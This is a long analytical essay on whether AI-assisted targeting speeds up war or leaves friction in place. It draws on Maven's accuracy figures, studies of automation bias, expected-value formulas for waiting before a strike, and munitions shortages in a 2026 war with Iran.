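Sceptics of the hyperwar thesis argue that accidents and bad information cause much of the delay and error in war, and that thinking faster fixes neither problem. Deciding on the spot avoids the risk that facts will change after an order is written, but the decision still fails if the facts were wrong. The sceptics usually start from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer of the Napoleonic Wars whose main book was unfinished when he died in 1831.

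### What Clausewitz claimed

In *On War*, Clausewitz compares an army on campaign to a traveller who expects to finish an easy journey by evening. At the second-to-last station there are no fresh horses, or only bad ones. The road turns hilly and rough, night falls, and the traveller is glad to find any lodging. No single obstacle is serious, but together they ruin the plan. Clausewitz calls this friction and thinks it is what separates real war from war on paper.

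An army consists of individuals, and even the least important soldier can hold it up. Danger, exhaustion and chance make this worse. Fog can hide the enemy or keep a report from reaching the general. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. A computer that planned such a march in a second instead of an hour would save much less time than the rain adds.

Clausewitz writes that many intelligence reports in war contradict one another, even more are false, and most are doubtful. He considers a contradiction lucky because it makes an officer look again. It is much worse, he says, when reports seem to confirm one another and the officer, pressed for time, makes a decision that soon proves foolish.

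Clausewitz thinks that experience teaches commanders how much precision to expect, and that a strong will can drive an army through friction, though it also wears the army out. But he does not measure friction, so readers cannot determine from his book how much remains once an army has satellites and radios.

### How data goes wrong

Data friction is the modern form of his complaint about reports. The table shows how it could affect the hunt for a missile truck.

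| Source of friction | How it delays the decision | How it corrupts the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Collection gap | Staff wait for a drone or satellite | Staff take an unwatched area for an empty one |
| Stale record | Hardly at all, unless someone checks the date | The map shows the truck where it was yesterday |
| Incompatible formats | Someone has to convert or retype the data | A conversion error puts the truck in the wrong place |
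| Classification barrier | Staff wait for permission to share a report | The crew acts without knowing that the report exists |
| Lost link | Video and orders arrive late or not at all | The map keeps showing the last known position |
| Jamming | The same, for as long as the enemy keeps it up | False navigation signals mislead the drone about its own position |
| Decoy | Analysts who suspect a trick look again | The force wastes a missile on a dummy |
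| Unfamiliar conditions | Engineers have to retrain the software | The software misses trucks or flags tractors |

Outdated records are especially dangerous because they cause almost no delay that might warn staff of a problem. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. According to the official American explanation, the embassy had moved to that site in 1996, but the databases that staff used to check targets did not have its new location, so the check did not reveal the mistake.

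Some collection gaps come from physics. *Clausewitz in Space* (Carlson and Gurantz, 2022) lists the difficulty of manoeuvring spacecraft among four sources of friction in military space operations. A commander who wants another look at a wood cannot simply keep a satellite above it.

Project Maven ran into incompatible formats at the start. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China that the military had kept several years of drone video in cupboards. The team could not integrate this video with current systems, so it had to arrange for new footage. People then had to label the objects in the footage before software could learn from it. Volunteers from the armed services labelled inconsistently, and some got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. The government agency that now oversees part of Maven has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

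Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, trace some of these problems to organisation. Typically, one military unit runs the computers, another builds the models and a third uses them, often in isolation from one another. A model that performs well in the laboratory may then fail in the field because the data it needs is not available there.

Barriers to sharing data are often deliberate. According to Bateman and Manson, American staff who passed locations to Ukraine in 2022 called them "points of information" to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. The software could find a Russian vehicle in seconds, but lawyers and officials still decided what the Americans could say about it.

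A data link can also help the enemy even when it works. In an essay for CSIS, Johnson recalls that Shiite militia fighters in 2009 used off-the-shelf software to intercept unsecured video from American Predator drones. The Americans were still receiving accurate video on time.

### Target recognition outside the desert

Maven scored well below human analysts overall in 2024 tests, but its accuracy varied widely by place. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* notes that the training data came mostly from deserts, and accuracy fell elsewhere.

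According to Manson's account in The Wire China, detection scores dropped to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines for algorithms that had become good enough in desert conditions, because the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The software could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so it could not assess damage. Retraining brought the scores back up, but this took time.

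A score of 30 per cent might mean that the software missed most of the tanks or that most of its detections were wrong, and these failures have different remedies. The Maven team also lacked a baseline for human performance, so it struggled to say whether the algorithms were better or worse than people. Its members argued that the comparison was unfair, since software could search far more ground than any analyst and leave people to check what it found. Even so, the drop in Ukraine was serious enough that the Americans rebuilt the software in the first weeks of the war.

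More recent evidence is mixed and less exact. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and in summer 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson said in 2026 that accuracy at sea was still lower than anyone would want. On a drone boat with one camera, one drop of spray can interrupt tracking, and a second lens would probably help more than a better model. She told Bateman that target recognition on board drones had not yet worked, partly because algorithms arrived late and were hard to fit to different aircraft.

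Unlike weather and landscape, people can deliberately fool the software. Scharre's book describes a test, retold in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, in which eight Marines tried to reach a DARPA detector built to recognise people without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The detector caught none of the eight, because it had learned what a walking person looks like and very little else.

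This was one small test of an early detector, and a current vision model would very likely notice a box with legs, as a human guard would have at the time. The result is still relevant because the Marines needed no technical knowledge to win. They only had to do something absent from the training data, and an enemy with a captured drone can keep experimenting until it finds such a trick.

### How a faster cycle spreads an error

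Automation can produce the run of agreeing reports that worried Clausewitz. Suppose one in five trucks of a certain type is a launcher, and a report of a launcher is four times as likely when the truck is a launcher as when it is not. A single report raises the probability from 20 to 50 per cent, and three independent reports raise it to 94 per cent. But if all three come from the same drone image, which one program labelled, another summarised and a third placed on the map, the probability is still 50 per cent, although the officer sees three reports that agree.

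The damage also depends on how long the mistake goes unnoticed:

wrong attacks before correction = *n* × *e* × *d*

Here *n* is the number of attacks per day, *e* is the share that a common fault spoils, and *d* is the number of days before someone finds the fault.

Suppose an outdated map makes 1 per cent of targets wrong, and staff discover the fault after half a day. By then, a force attacking 1,000 targets a day will have made five wrong attacks, and a force attacking 5,000 a day will have made 25. The two rates match the daily totals that GZERO Media gives for Maven, although processing a target is not the same as attacking it. To keep the number of wrong attacks at five, the faster force would have to find the fault in less than two and a half hours. Checks therefore have to speed up as much as attacks do, which is difficult for damage assessments when analysts have to wait for smoke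 to clear.

Errors in planning can spread even when every fact is right. Richard Farnell, a US Army officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that people looking at the same screen may disagree about what it means. In his example, an adversary declares a three-day exclusion zone at sea near an important island chain. The American commander must offer the president options, such as entering the zone, showing a presence outside it or applying pressure elsewhere. If staff ask an AI system for the best option before agreeing on the political aim and the acceptable risk, its plan may rest on one military service's assumptions. The other services, with different doctrine and measures of success, may find the plan unrealistic or interpret it differently.

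Farnell's scenario is invented and he offers no measurements, so it shows how AI could expose differences between the services but not how often it does. Exposing them may also be useful, and he recommends using AI to find where staffs disagree. If a disagreement surfaces during planning, staffs can resolve it before it could cause an operation to fail.

### Whether AI reduces friction

Most of these problems are older than AI, and software is often the best remedy for them. In 2007 the National Security Agency (NSA) deployed the Real Time Regional Gateway in Iraq to help counter roadside bombs. The system combined intercepted signals with satellite images, material from raids and reports from the ground. According to Grossman and Goldman, processing all this inside the country cut the time information took to reach troops from days or weeks to hours or minutes. Goldman works for the NSA,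 so this is partly the agency's account of its own success. But the explanation is plausible, because much of the old delay came from moving and combining data, which computers do well.

Fusing data from different sources can make a decision better as well as faster. If a drone image and a radio intercept independently point to a launcher, analysts can be more confident it is there than if they had three copies of one image. *Raven Sentry* (Spahr, 2024) describes an AI system that helped predict insurgent attacks in Afghanistan in 2019 and 2020. Spahr attributes its success partly to an unusually talented team and a command open to innovation, so another headquarters might not get the same result from the same software. DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield* covers a 2026 exercise in which V Corps simulated a defence of NATO's eastern flank. In it, the US Army makes a broader claim, that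 the Maven system helps analysts get through thousands of hours of video. The claim is official publicity and concerns the volume of data rather than the analysts' accuracy.

Software might also check its own work. In an NPR interview by Burnett and Kelly (2026), Manson says she has heard that AI's capacity for error can be limited fairly well, a claim she thinks needs continual testing. A second pass can catch a model's faulty reasoning, but it is much less likely to catch an outdated address if both passes use the same database.

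Watts (2004) argues in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* that combat outcomes depend on the difference between the two sides' friction, rather than on how much either side has. A force whose software misidentifies a third of the enemy's trucks may still beat one that cannot find its opponent's trucks at all. Bad data is therefore unlikely to keep machines out of war, since armed forces will use flawed software if it leaves them less confused than their opponents.

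Watts draws little comfort from it, however. He expects technology that reduces friction in one area to greatly increase it in others, and he warns that digital networks may greatly expand the scope for deception. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, likewise finds that new technologies reduce some kinds of friction while amplifying others. The claim is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of total friction. Watts judges that the winning side in the 1991 Gulf War had about as much of it as the Germans had in France in 1940, but concedes that measuring it precisely would be immensely difficult. His narrower point about deception is easier to accept, because a false report that once misled one headquarters can now appear on every screen in the network.

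Having better information than the enemy also has limits. Watts observes that even perfect information is useless to a force with no good options left. And a force's errors do civilians just as much harm when the enemy's information is worse.

Jamming can favour autonomy. A remotely piloted drone needs its link for the whole attack, but one with its own guidance software can continue without it, as some Ukrainian drones do in the last part of their flight. Fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming, but The Wire China reports that planners do not expect it to work in a battle over Taiwan. Jamming is therefore one of the better arguments for letting machines choose targets there, though the attack would then depend on recognition software, which has so far worked poorly on board drones.

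Commanders may accept that weakness at sea. Manson describes the argument that almost anything the software detects in a declared area will be hostile once civilian ships have had time to leave. The calculation for the launchers in the valley supports this, because a mediocre classifier raises few false alarms when there are few harmless objects to flag. But the commander still has to keep friendly vessels out, and a merchant ship with a broken engine may be unable to leave.

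### What better models can remove

More capable models should remove much of the friction that arises when a force has data it cannot use. They can translate between formats, search years of video, and detect when a record is old or when three reports share one source. They should also need fewer new images before they can recognise a tank in snow.

Algorithms cannot supply a fact that no sensor recorded. During the Second World War, British controllers used a simple geometric rule to direct fighters towards German bombers. According to Grossman and Goldman, the rule saved several minutes and raised the interception rate to about 90 per cent if the controllers knew the bombers' altitude. A better rule would not have told them the altitude. Similarly, a drone with excellent recognition software cannot learn over a jammed radio that its target has surrendered. A model also cannot decide who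 may see a secret or which political aim the services should share, although it can make disagreement about these questions obvious sooner.

The effect of decoys is harder to judge. Better models will detect many of today's decoys, especially if they can compare a vehicle's shape with its heat and radio signals. But the enemy can also use AI to design decoys and test them against similar models, so neither side is likely to keep the advantage for long.

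Unfamiliar conditions matter most at the start of a war, when a force has the fewest images of how its enemy fights. Lacey expects machines to decide the opening battles, but their training data would fit worst then. Preparation can improve the fit, as the American collection of Chinese ship images is meant to do. But a careful enemy will keep some equipment and tactics hidden until the fighting begins.

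## When slower judgement is worth more than speed

When the data is poor, an officer may make a better decision by waiting for another picture, but waiting also gives the target time to escape. A simple calculation shows when the delay is worth it.

### What a second look is worth

Suppose analysts believe that a truck in a drone's video is a missile launcher, and that such judgements are right 70 per cent of the time. If the commander values destroying a launcher at 10 and destroying a farmer's truck at −50, firing at once has an average value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50, or −8, which is worse than not firing.

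If the officer waits a few minutes while the drone circles round to see the truck from the side, 90 per cent of strikes will hit a real launcher, but one truck in ten will reach the trees first. If hitting a launcher scores 10, hitting anything else scores −50 and losing the truck scores 0, the expected score from waiting is 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50), or 3.6.

Now suppose the civilians have left the area, so a wrong strike hits a wreck or a decoy and loses only 5. The trees are also so close that 40 per cent of trucks escape while the officer waits. Firing at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5, or 5.5. Waiting is worth 0.6 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5), or 5.1, so firing at once is slightly better.

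The general formulas are:

value of firing now = *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

value of waiting = (1 − *L*)(*qB* − (1 − *q*)*C*)

*p* is the share of strikes that would be correct if made immediately, and *q* is the share that would be correct after waiting. *B* is the benefit of a correct strike, *C* is the harm from a wrong one, and *L* is the chance of losing the target. Firing now is better than not firing at all only if *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). With *B* at 10, that threshold is 83 per cent when *C* is 50 and 33 per cent when *C* is 5.

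Waiting helps only if the officer learns something. If the drone comes back with the same view of the same roof, *q* is no higher than *p*, and the delay only lets targets escape. AI can reduce the losses from waiting, because software that analyses the new picture in seconds leaves the truck less time to get away. In the second example, waiting becomes the better choice once fewer than about 35 per cent of trucks escape.

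### Prediction and judgement

The 70 per cent in this example is a prediction, while the 10 and the 50 are judgements about what each outcome is worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) use this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence in War* to argue that AI will make people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. The drone's images are data. Prediction means using them to fill in missing information, such as whether the truck is a launcher. Judgement means deciding how good it would be to hit a launcher and how bad it would be to hit a lorry. The missile strike is the action.

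Machine learning has made prediction much cheaper. When a good gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, so cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect cheaper prediction to increase the demand for data and judgement in the same way. If a headquarters used to find ten possible launchers a day and now finds 1,000, it has to decide 1,000 times a day whether a strike is worth the risk to people nearby.

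If a commander can delegate these decisions in advance, one judgement covers all of them, and authority moves towards the top of the organisation. If each case has its own complications, someone has to judge each one, and authority moves down to junior personnel. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment, while the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient. They sort military tasks by the amount of data available and the difficulty of the judgement:

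| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

The scheme helps explain why so few people object to automatic missile defence. Engineers can test these systems many times, and a crew under attack seldom has to consider whether to stop an incoming missile. Most other combat decisions involve worse data and harder judgements.

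The enemy can make both problems worse. If AI becomes good at finding launchers in open country, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the enemy to respond by feeding the software false data or by offering targets that are morally harder to attack. A launcher parked beside a school would be such a target. They think wars fought with AI could become longer and less decisive, which is almost the opposite of hyperwar. In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they also expect friction within armed forces and chronic controversy.

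The comparison with bread and butter has limits. The Living Library's *Prediction Judgment and Complexity* summarises an economic model in which prediction and judgement support each other only while judgement is not too difficult. In the model, the effect of better prediction also depends heavily on whether it allows decisions to be automated. The truck example shows how it could. At 70 per cent accuracy, the decision depends on whether a mistake means a loss of 5 or 50. At 99.9 per cent, firing is worthwhile even if the loss is 5,000, so one standing rule could replace thousands of separate judgements about how bad a mistake would be.

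Other judgements would remain, such as whether to attack any launcher while diplomats are negotiating a ceasefire. Today's language models can discuss such questions, unlike the machine learning systems Goldfarb and Lindsay had in mind. But a government still has to decide whose values count, and better advice does not settle who has the right to risk a farmer's life. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is therefore good evidence that human judgement will keep its value, but weaker evidence that people must exercise it at the moment of each attack.

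### Whether machines can explain as well as predict

Hunter and Bowen (2023) go further in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, arguing that machine learning cannot supply the kind of reasoning that command requires. Machine learning generalises from examples (induction), while commanders need to find explanations for puzzling things (abduction). TechTalks' *Abductive inference* traces the idea of abduction to Charles Sanders Peirce, a nineteenth-century American scientist.

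If an enemy division's radios fall silent, and such silence came before a withdrawal in eight of the last ten cases, induction predicts a withdrawal. But an officer who notices the division's fuel lorries moving forward may suspect that it is hiding preparations for an attack, even if none of the ten earlier cases included both clues. Hunter and Bowen argue that induction and the officer's kind of reasoning are not interchangeable, and that more data and computing power will therefore not make AI much more useful in tactical or strategic command.

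The biggest hurdle, they say, is undecidability, which means that no program can answer every question of certain kinds. They cite a proof that even the card game *Magic: The Gathering* can raise such questions. This is a weak argument for human commanders, because people cannot answer all of those questions either, and winning a battle only requires deciding better than the opponent.

The claim that machines can only generalise from data has also become much harder to defend since AI models proved major open theorems in 2026. To find a new proof, a model has to devise intermediate claims that nobody has written down and test whether they help prove the theorem. This is close to abduction, and far from repeating the most common pattern in past examples. How a system learned also does not determine everything it can do later. People learn from experience too, and Hunter and Bowen do not doubt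 that people can explain things.

Proving theorems is still very different from commanding troops. In mathematics, no opponent falsifies the axioms, and a computer can check every step of a proof. A commander who guesses why the enemy's radios have gone silent may not learn the answer until the attack begins, and the enemy may have planned the silence to suggest a withdrawal. There are also few recent wars between major powers to learn from. A current AI model could list a dozen explanations for the silence, but its success in mathematics is weak evidence that it would choose the right one.

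Older game-playing systems, though skilled, could fail against an unusual opponent. According to Hunter and Bowen, Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that the 2020 dogfighting contest reveals much about war, because a simpler threat fooled the AI after it had become used to complex ones. Hunter and Bowen also cite a 2023 report of a person beating a machine at Go.

Johnson, in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, reaches a similar conclusion from Clausewitz's point that war is directed at a living opponent who reacts. Small actions can have very large effects, and the same situation never occurs twice. Johnson accepts that automation is generally useful when information is good and judgements are fairly predictable. He admits that human decisions in the chaos of war are far from perfect, and claims only that experience, emotion and culture give people "a sporting chance"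 of judging well. This claim is more cautious than Hunter and Bowen's and easier to believe, but how good that chance is depends on how people behave when a machine advises them.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

A second look is worth little if the officer accepts whatever the software recommends. Psychologists call this automation bias. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

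For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Participants then usually received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people who knew a little more and 16 per cent among those who knew the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more trusting of AI, although these figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones.

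Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, so they seem to have paid attention to its reliability.

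Cadets were no better than civilians at accepting correct advice. Kahn and her colleagues counted rejections in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. These figures probably exaggerate distrust, because they seem to include cadets who kept their answer because it was already right. The cadets' total of 516 trials is about the same as the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice.

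The cadets were also calm, and they took the survey three years after the civilians. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was probably not representative of the average military.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people often deferred to a machine. In their simulation of drone strikes, participants saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which it had carried. A robot then advised them, but its advice was random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment, with 135 people, and 67.3 per cent in the second, with 423. Before the advice, their accuracy was 72.1 per cent in the first experiment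 and 65.0 per cent in the second. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8 and 41.3 per cent respectively.

Holbrook's participants could look at the picture for as long as they liked, but the symbol did not reappear. They also never learned whether they had been right, so they could not find out that the robot's advice was worthless. The cadets had a guide and could see the features they needed. The two studies measure slightly different things, but the contrast suggests that reviewers resist bad advice better when they can check the evidence themselves. An officer who sees only a box on a map and a confidence score is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

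Time pressure has more mixed effects. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and could change their own. They did so in 17.7 per cent of trials after a two-second look and 14.8 per cent after a ten-second look. The researchers expected hurried participants to accept more of the system's errors, but found no statistically significant difference. The system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

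*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports a clearer loss of accuracy from haste. Participants were right 90.4 per cent of the time under low time pressure and 83.7 per cent under high pressure, mostly because they missed more of the items they were looking for. An automated aid did not improve accuracy, which was 86.3 per cent with it and 88.3 per cent without it.

People may also resist a machine's advice more on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, several participants doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none said they had followed it blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence than Holbrook's counts of what people did, because people may not notice how much advice influenced them.

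### Choices that never reach the officer

In all these experiments, people could see the alternatives. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports the military's Special Operations Command, describes what happens when they cannot. An officer who sees three buildings on a screen and attacks the wrong one because the software recommended it is showing automation bias. In the triage trap, the screen shows only one building. The officer can approve or reject it, but never learns that two others were almost as likely to be the target.

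Talbert saw a minor version of this while playing the enemy in a training exercise. An AI system was watching a hotel's cameras for a member of the opposing team, who left by a side exit, head down and in a simple disguise. The software gave that camera a low priority and moved better matches up the list. Another sensor later suggested that the person had left, and an analyst who rewound the video recognised their uneven walk. Talbert's team found the mistake only because it had a second source of information and could still watch the original footage.

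Johnson's article gives a broader reason to expect such problems. He argues that the line between machine prediction and human judgement will increasingly blur, so limiting AI to tactical decisions will not contain its strategic effects. For example, a ranked list of targets looks like a set of predictions, but somebody has to judge whether a launcher matters more than a radar. An officer who works down the list follows that judgement, perhaps without knowing who made it or why. Goldfarb and Lindsay's four parts are useful for analysing a decision, but software can combine prediction and judgement on one screen.

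Talbert wants doctrine to state when software must show competing explanations, other targets or the uncertainty in its output. He also suggests that one person should find a target and another should approve the strike, giving a one-sentence reason. The software would hide its confidence score until an analyst had recorded a first judgement, and questioning a target would take no more clicks than approving it.

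The requirement to show alternatives most directly addresses the trap, but nobody has time to look at everything. A headquarters could have the software show the second-best target whenever the top two scores are close, and have analysts check a random sample of what the software discarded. The sample would show how often the filter removes something important.

Hiding the confidence score until the analyst has answered may achieve less. Holbrook's participants recorded their own judgement before they heard from the robot, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed. An analyst who has committed to an answer also needs evidence to defend it, so access to the original footage is probably worth more than a delay in showing the score.

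### When hesitation costs more

Talbert accepts that a slow force may be destroyed in a war between equals, and he would relax some of his safeguards for missile defence and for stopping swarms. Acting quickly can also score higher under the formula for waiting, even when mistakes do serious harm. Suppose the launcher is about to fire at a crowded port, so a correct strike is worth 100 instead of 10. A wrong strike is still worth minus 50, and 40 per cent of targets escape during the wait. Striking at once is then worth 55 and waiting is worth 51. Some of the people a careful officer hopes to protect may die because of the delay.

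Human judgement under stress can also be very poor. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and her colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement.

Officials make similar mistakes outside combat. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian security officials from over forty countries. Statements they rated 90 per cent likely to be true were true only about 57 per cent of the time. They were especially prone to believing false statements, which in targeting would mean identifying launchers that are not there.

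Overconfidence can make even a careful calculation dangerous. If a correct strike scores 10 and a wrong one scores −50, a strike that is 90 per cent likely to be right has an expected value of 4. But if strikes rated 90 per cent likely to be right are right only 57 per cent of the time, the expected value is about −16. The survey covered general questions about world affairs, so its error rate does not apply directly to trained analysts looking at trucks. Still, an officer who feels sure after a second look may be much less accurate than the calculation assumes.

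A human check can even make a good system less accurate. In Hua's experiment, participants who had looked at the faces for ten seconds were right 79.8 per cent of the time with the system's help, while the system alone was right 92.3 per cent. They corrected too few of its errors and overruled too many of its correct answers. For a narrow task like this, with a known error rate and a clear right answer, it may be better to let the machine decide and have people investigate doubtful cases.

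That result supports automating face matching, and perhaps the recognition of familiar vehicles, but it does not help a commander decide whether striking a launcher is worth the risk to people in a nearby farmhouse. It also depends on the system staying accurate. Hua's participants knew the true error rate in advance, but an officer facing a new kind of decoy would not.

Training can somewhat improve human judgement. In the survey of security officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. West Point's teaching about AI may also partly explain why its cadets accepted fewer wrong answers, although Kahn and her colleagues could not isolate its effect. Both results come from people answering questions in safety, and exhausted officers may lose much of the benefit.

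## Munitions, supply and attrition as limits on tempo

A force needs a weapon within range to strike a target, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Software that finds targets faster does not speed up aircraft refuelling or missile production. Sceptics therefore expect supply to set the pace of a long war, however quickly each side decides. The war with Iran, which the United States began on 28 February 2026 as Operation Epic Fury, is a useful test because American forces had AI-assisted targeting but fired missiles that American factories could not quickly replace.

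### When targeting is no longer the slowest step

Suppose an air force has 100 aircraft, of which 70 are fit to fly each day. If each makes two flights a day and drops two bombs per flight, the force can attack at most 280 targets a day with one bomb each. If analysts can approve only 100 targets a day, software that raises this to 1,000 will nearly triple the number of attacks, but approving more than 280 targets will not increase it further. Repairing ten more aircraft would add 40 attacks a day, and a fuel shortage that limited each aircraft to one flight would halve the total.

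The extra targets still have some value, because a commander with 1,000 to choose from can attack the 280 that matter most. Beyond 280 targets, faster targeting mainly improves the choice of targets and no longer raises the number of attacks.

The same limit is clearer for ships. According to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, an American destroyer or cruiser typically carries between 10 and 61 Tomahawks, long-range cruise missiles for attacking land targets, and must return to port to reload. If a ship with 60 Tomahawks needs ten days to sail to port, load and come back, it can fire an average of only six a day, however quickly headquarters sends it targets. CSIS thinks that in the first 39 days of the war the Navy may have fired nearly all the Tomahawks it had in the region, while about two thirds of the national stock remained elsewhere.

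### How long a stockpile lasts

A force that uses missiles faster than its factories make them will eventually run out:

days until empty = stock / (daily use − daily production)

A force that starts with 3,000 missiles, gets one new missile a day and fires 50 a day runs out after 61 days. If faster targeting lets it fire 100 a day, it runs out after 30. After that it can fire only one a day, however fast it can find targets. The faster rate helps only if the extra early attacks achieve more than the same missiles would have achieved later.

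Raising production helps little once a war has started. Making five missiles a day instead of one would extend the 61 days to only 67. Production matters much more in the years before a war, when it builds the stock.

The formula also describes attrition, in which each side tries to destroy people and equipment faster than the other can replace them. The formula's main weakness is that it assumes a constant rate of fire, but commanders can ration a scarce missile or switch to another weapon.

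### What the war with Iran used up

In September the Defense Department's inspector general sent Congress a report on the costs of the Iran war, quoted in Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026). The operation cost an estimated $33.4 billion up to 30 June, including $22.3 billion, about two thirds, for munitions. The inspector general found that munitions use had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls" and exposed bottlenecks in the factories that supply replacements.

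The Pentagon keeps the size of its missile stocks secret. The best public estimates come from Mark Cancian and Chris Park at CSIS, who add up 20 years of deliveries listed in budget documents and subtract what the military has used in training, tests and earlier wars. *Severity Of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed In New Report* (Altman, 2026) gives most of their figures for the first 39 days, and Small Wars Journal gives the Patriot stock. The production rates are from CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. Patriot and THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) are interceptors that shoot down ballistic missiles.

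| Missile | Stock before the war | Used in 39 days | Made per year | Days until empty at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | about 3,100 | more than 1,000 | fewer than 200 | about 120 |
| THAAD | about 400 | 190–290 | 96 | 56–87 |
| Patriot | about 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | about 650, half for other countries | 65–89 |

The last column applies the formula to these estimates. In less than six weeks, American forces fired more than five years' production of Tomahawks and two to three years' production of THAAD interceptors. Lockheed Martin plans to raise Patriot production to 2,000 a year. Even if production had already reached that rate and the United States had kept every missile, its Patriot stock would have lasted only 75 to 107 days.

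None of these stocks ran out, because American forces did not keep firing at the average rate. At first they relied heavily on long-range missiles launched from beyond the reach of Iran's air defences. After destroying those defences, they could fly close enough to drop guided bombs. A 1,000-pound bomb with a guidance kit costs less than $100,000, while the JASSM, a stealthy air-launched cruise missile with a warhead of the same weight, costs $2.6 million. CSIS concluded in April that the United States had enough missiles to finish this war in any plausible scenario, but risked running short in the next one.

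A force that runs low on its best missiles can keep fighting by switching to bombs, but only if the enemy's air defences have already collapsed. For defence against ballistic missiles, CSIS sees no good substitute for Patriot and THAAD.

The JASSM also shows that how quickly missiles can be replaced depends on orders placed in peacetime. American aircraft fired more than 1,100, out of a stock that Small Wars Journal (2026) puts at 4,400. The Air Force had bought nearly 500 a year for a decade, so CSIS expects deliveries to replace those fired within several months to a year. Tomahawk purchases had averaged only 86 a year, and its stock will not recover until late 2030. CSIS estimates that a new order now takes about 52 months to arrive in full, and concludes that the problem today is time rather than money.

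Organisation seems to be a problem too. Al-Monitor's *Pentagon lacks unified plan to rebuild stockpiles drained by Iran war* (2026) reports that in November the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no "overarching plan" to monitor and rebuild its stocks. Lawrence's *The military lacks an ‘overarching plan’ to improve munition stockpiles* (2026) says this is partly because nobody has the job of making one. Pentagon officials largely agreed with the auditors' recommendations.

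### Whether the shortage changed American plans

Fighting resumed in July after a ceasefire in April. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* estimated that fewer than 1,000 Patriot and about 250 THAAD interceptors remained. Reisener (2026), in *Bare Shelves*, cites a CNN report that the military had used about 80 per cent of its 452 THAAD interceptors, which would leave only about 90. *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) also starts from 452 but puts the share used at only about 40 per cent. The CSIS estimate is easier to trust because its analysts publish their method, but outsiders cannot confirm which count is right while the real figures are secret.

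On 24 July President Trump met his advisers to consider a much larger bombing campaign, then put it aside. The dwindling supply of Patriot interceptors was a central concern, according to anonymous officials cited in Ynet's *Trump holds off major Iran escalation after Pentagon warns of interceptor shortage* (2026). General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly advised that large-scale combat could resume but might leave dangerously few interceptors in the Middle East. A week earlier an Iranian ballistic missile had got through American defences in Jordan and killed three soldiers. The advisers also worried about a wider regional war, the world economy and refugees, so the shortage was probably one reason among several.

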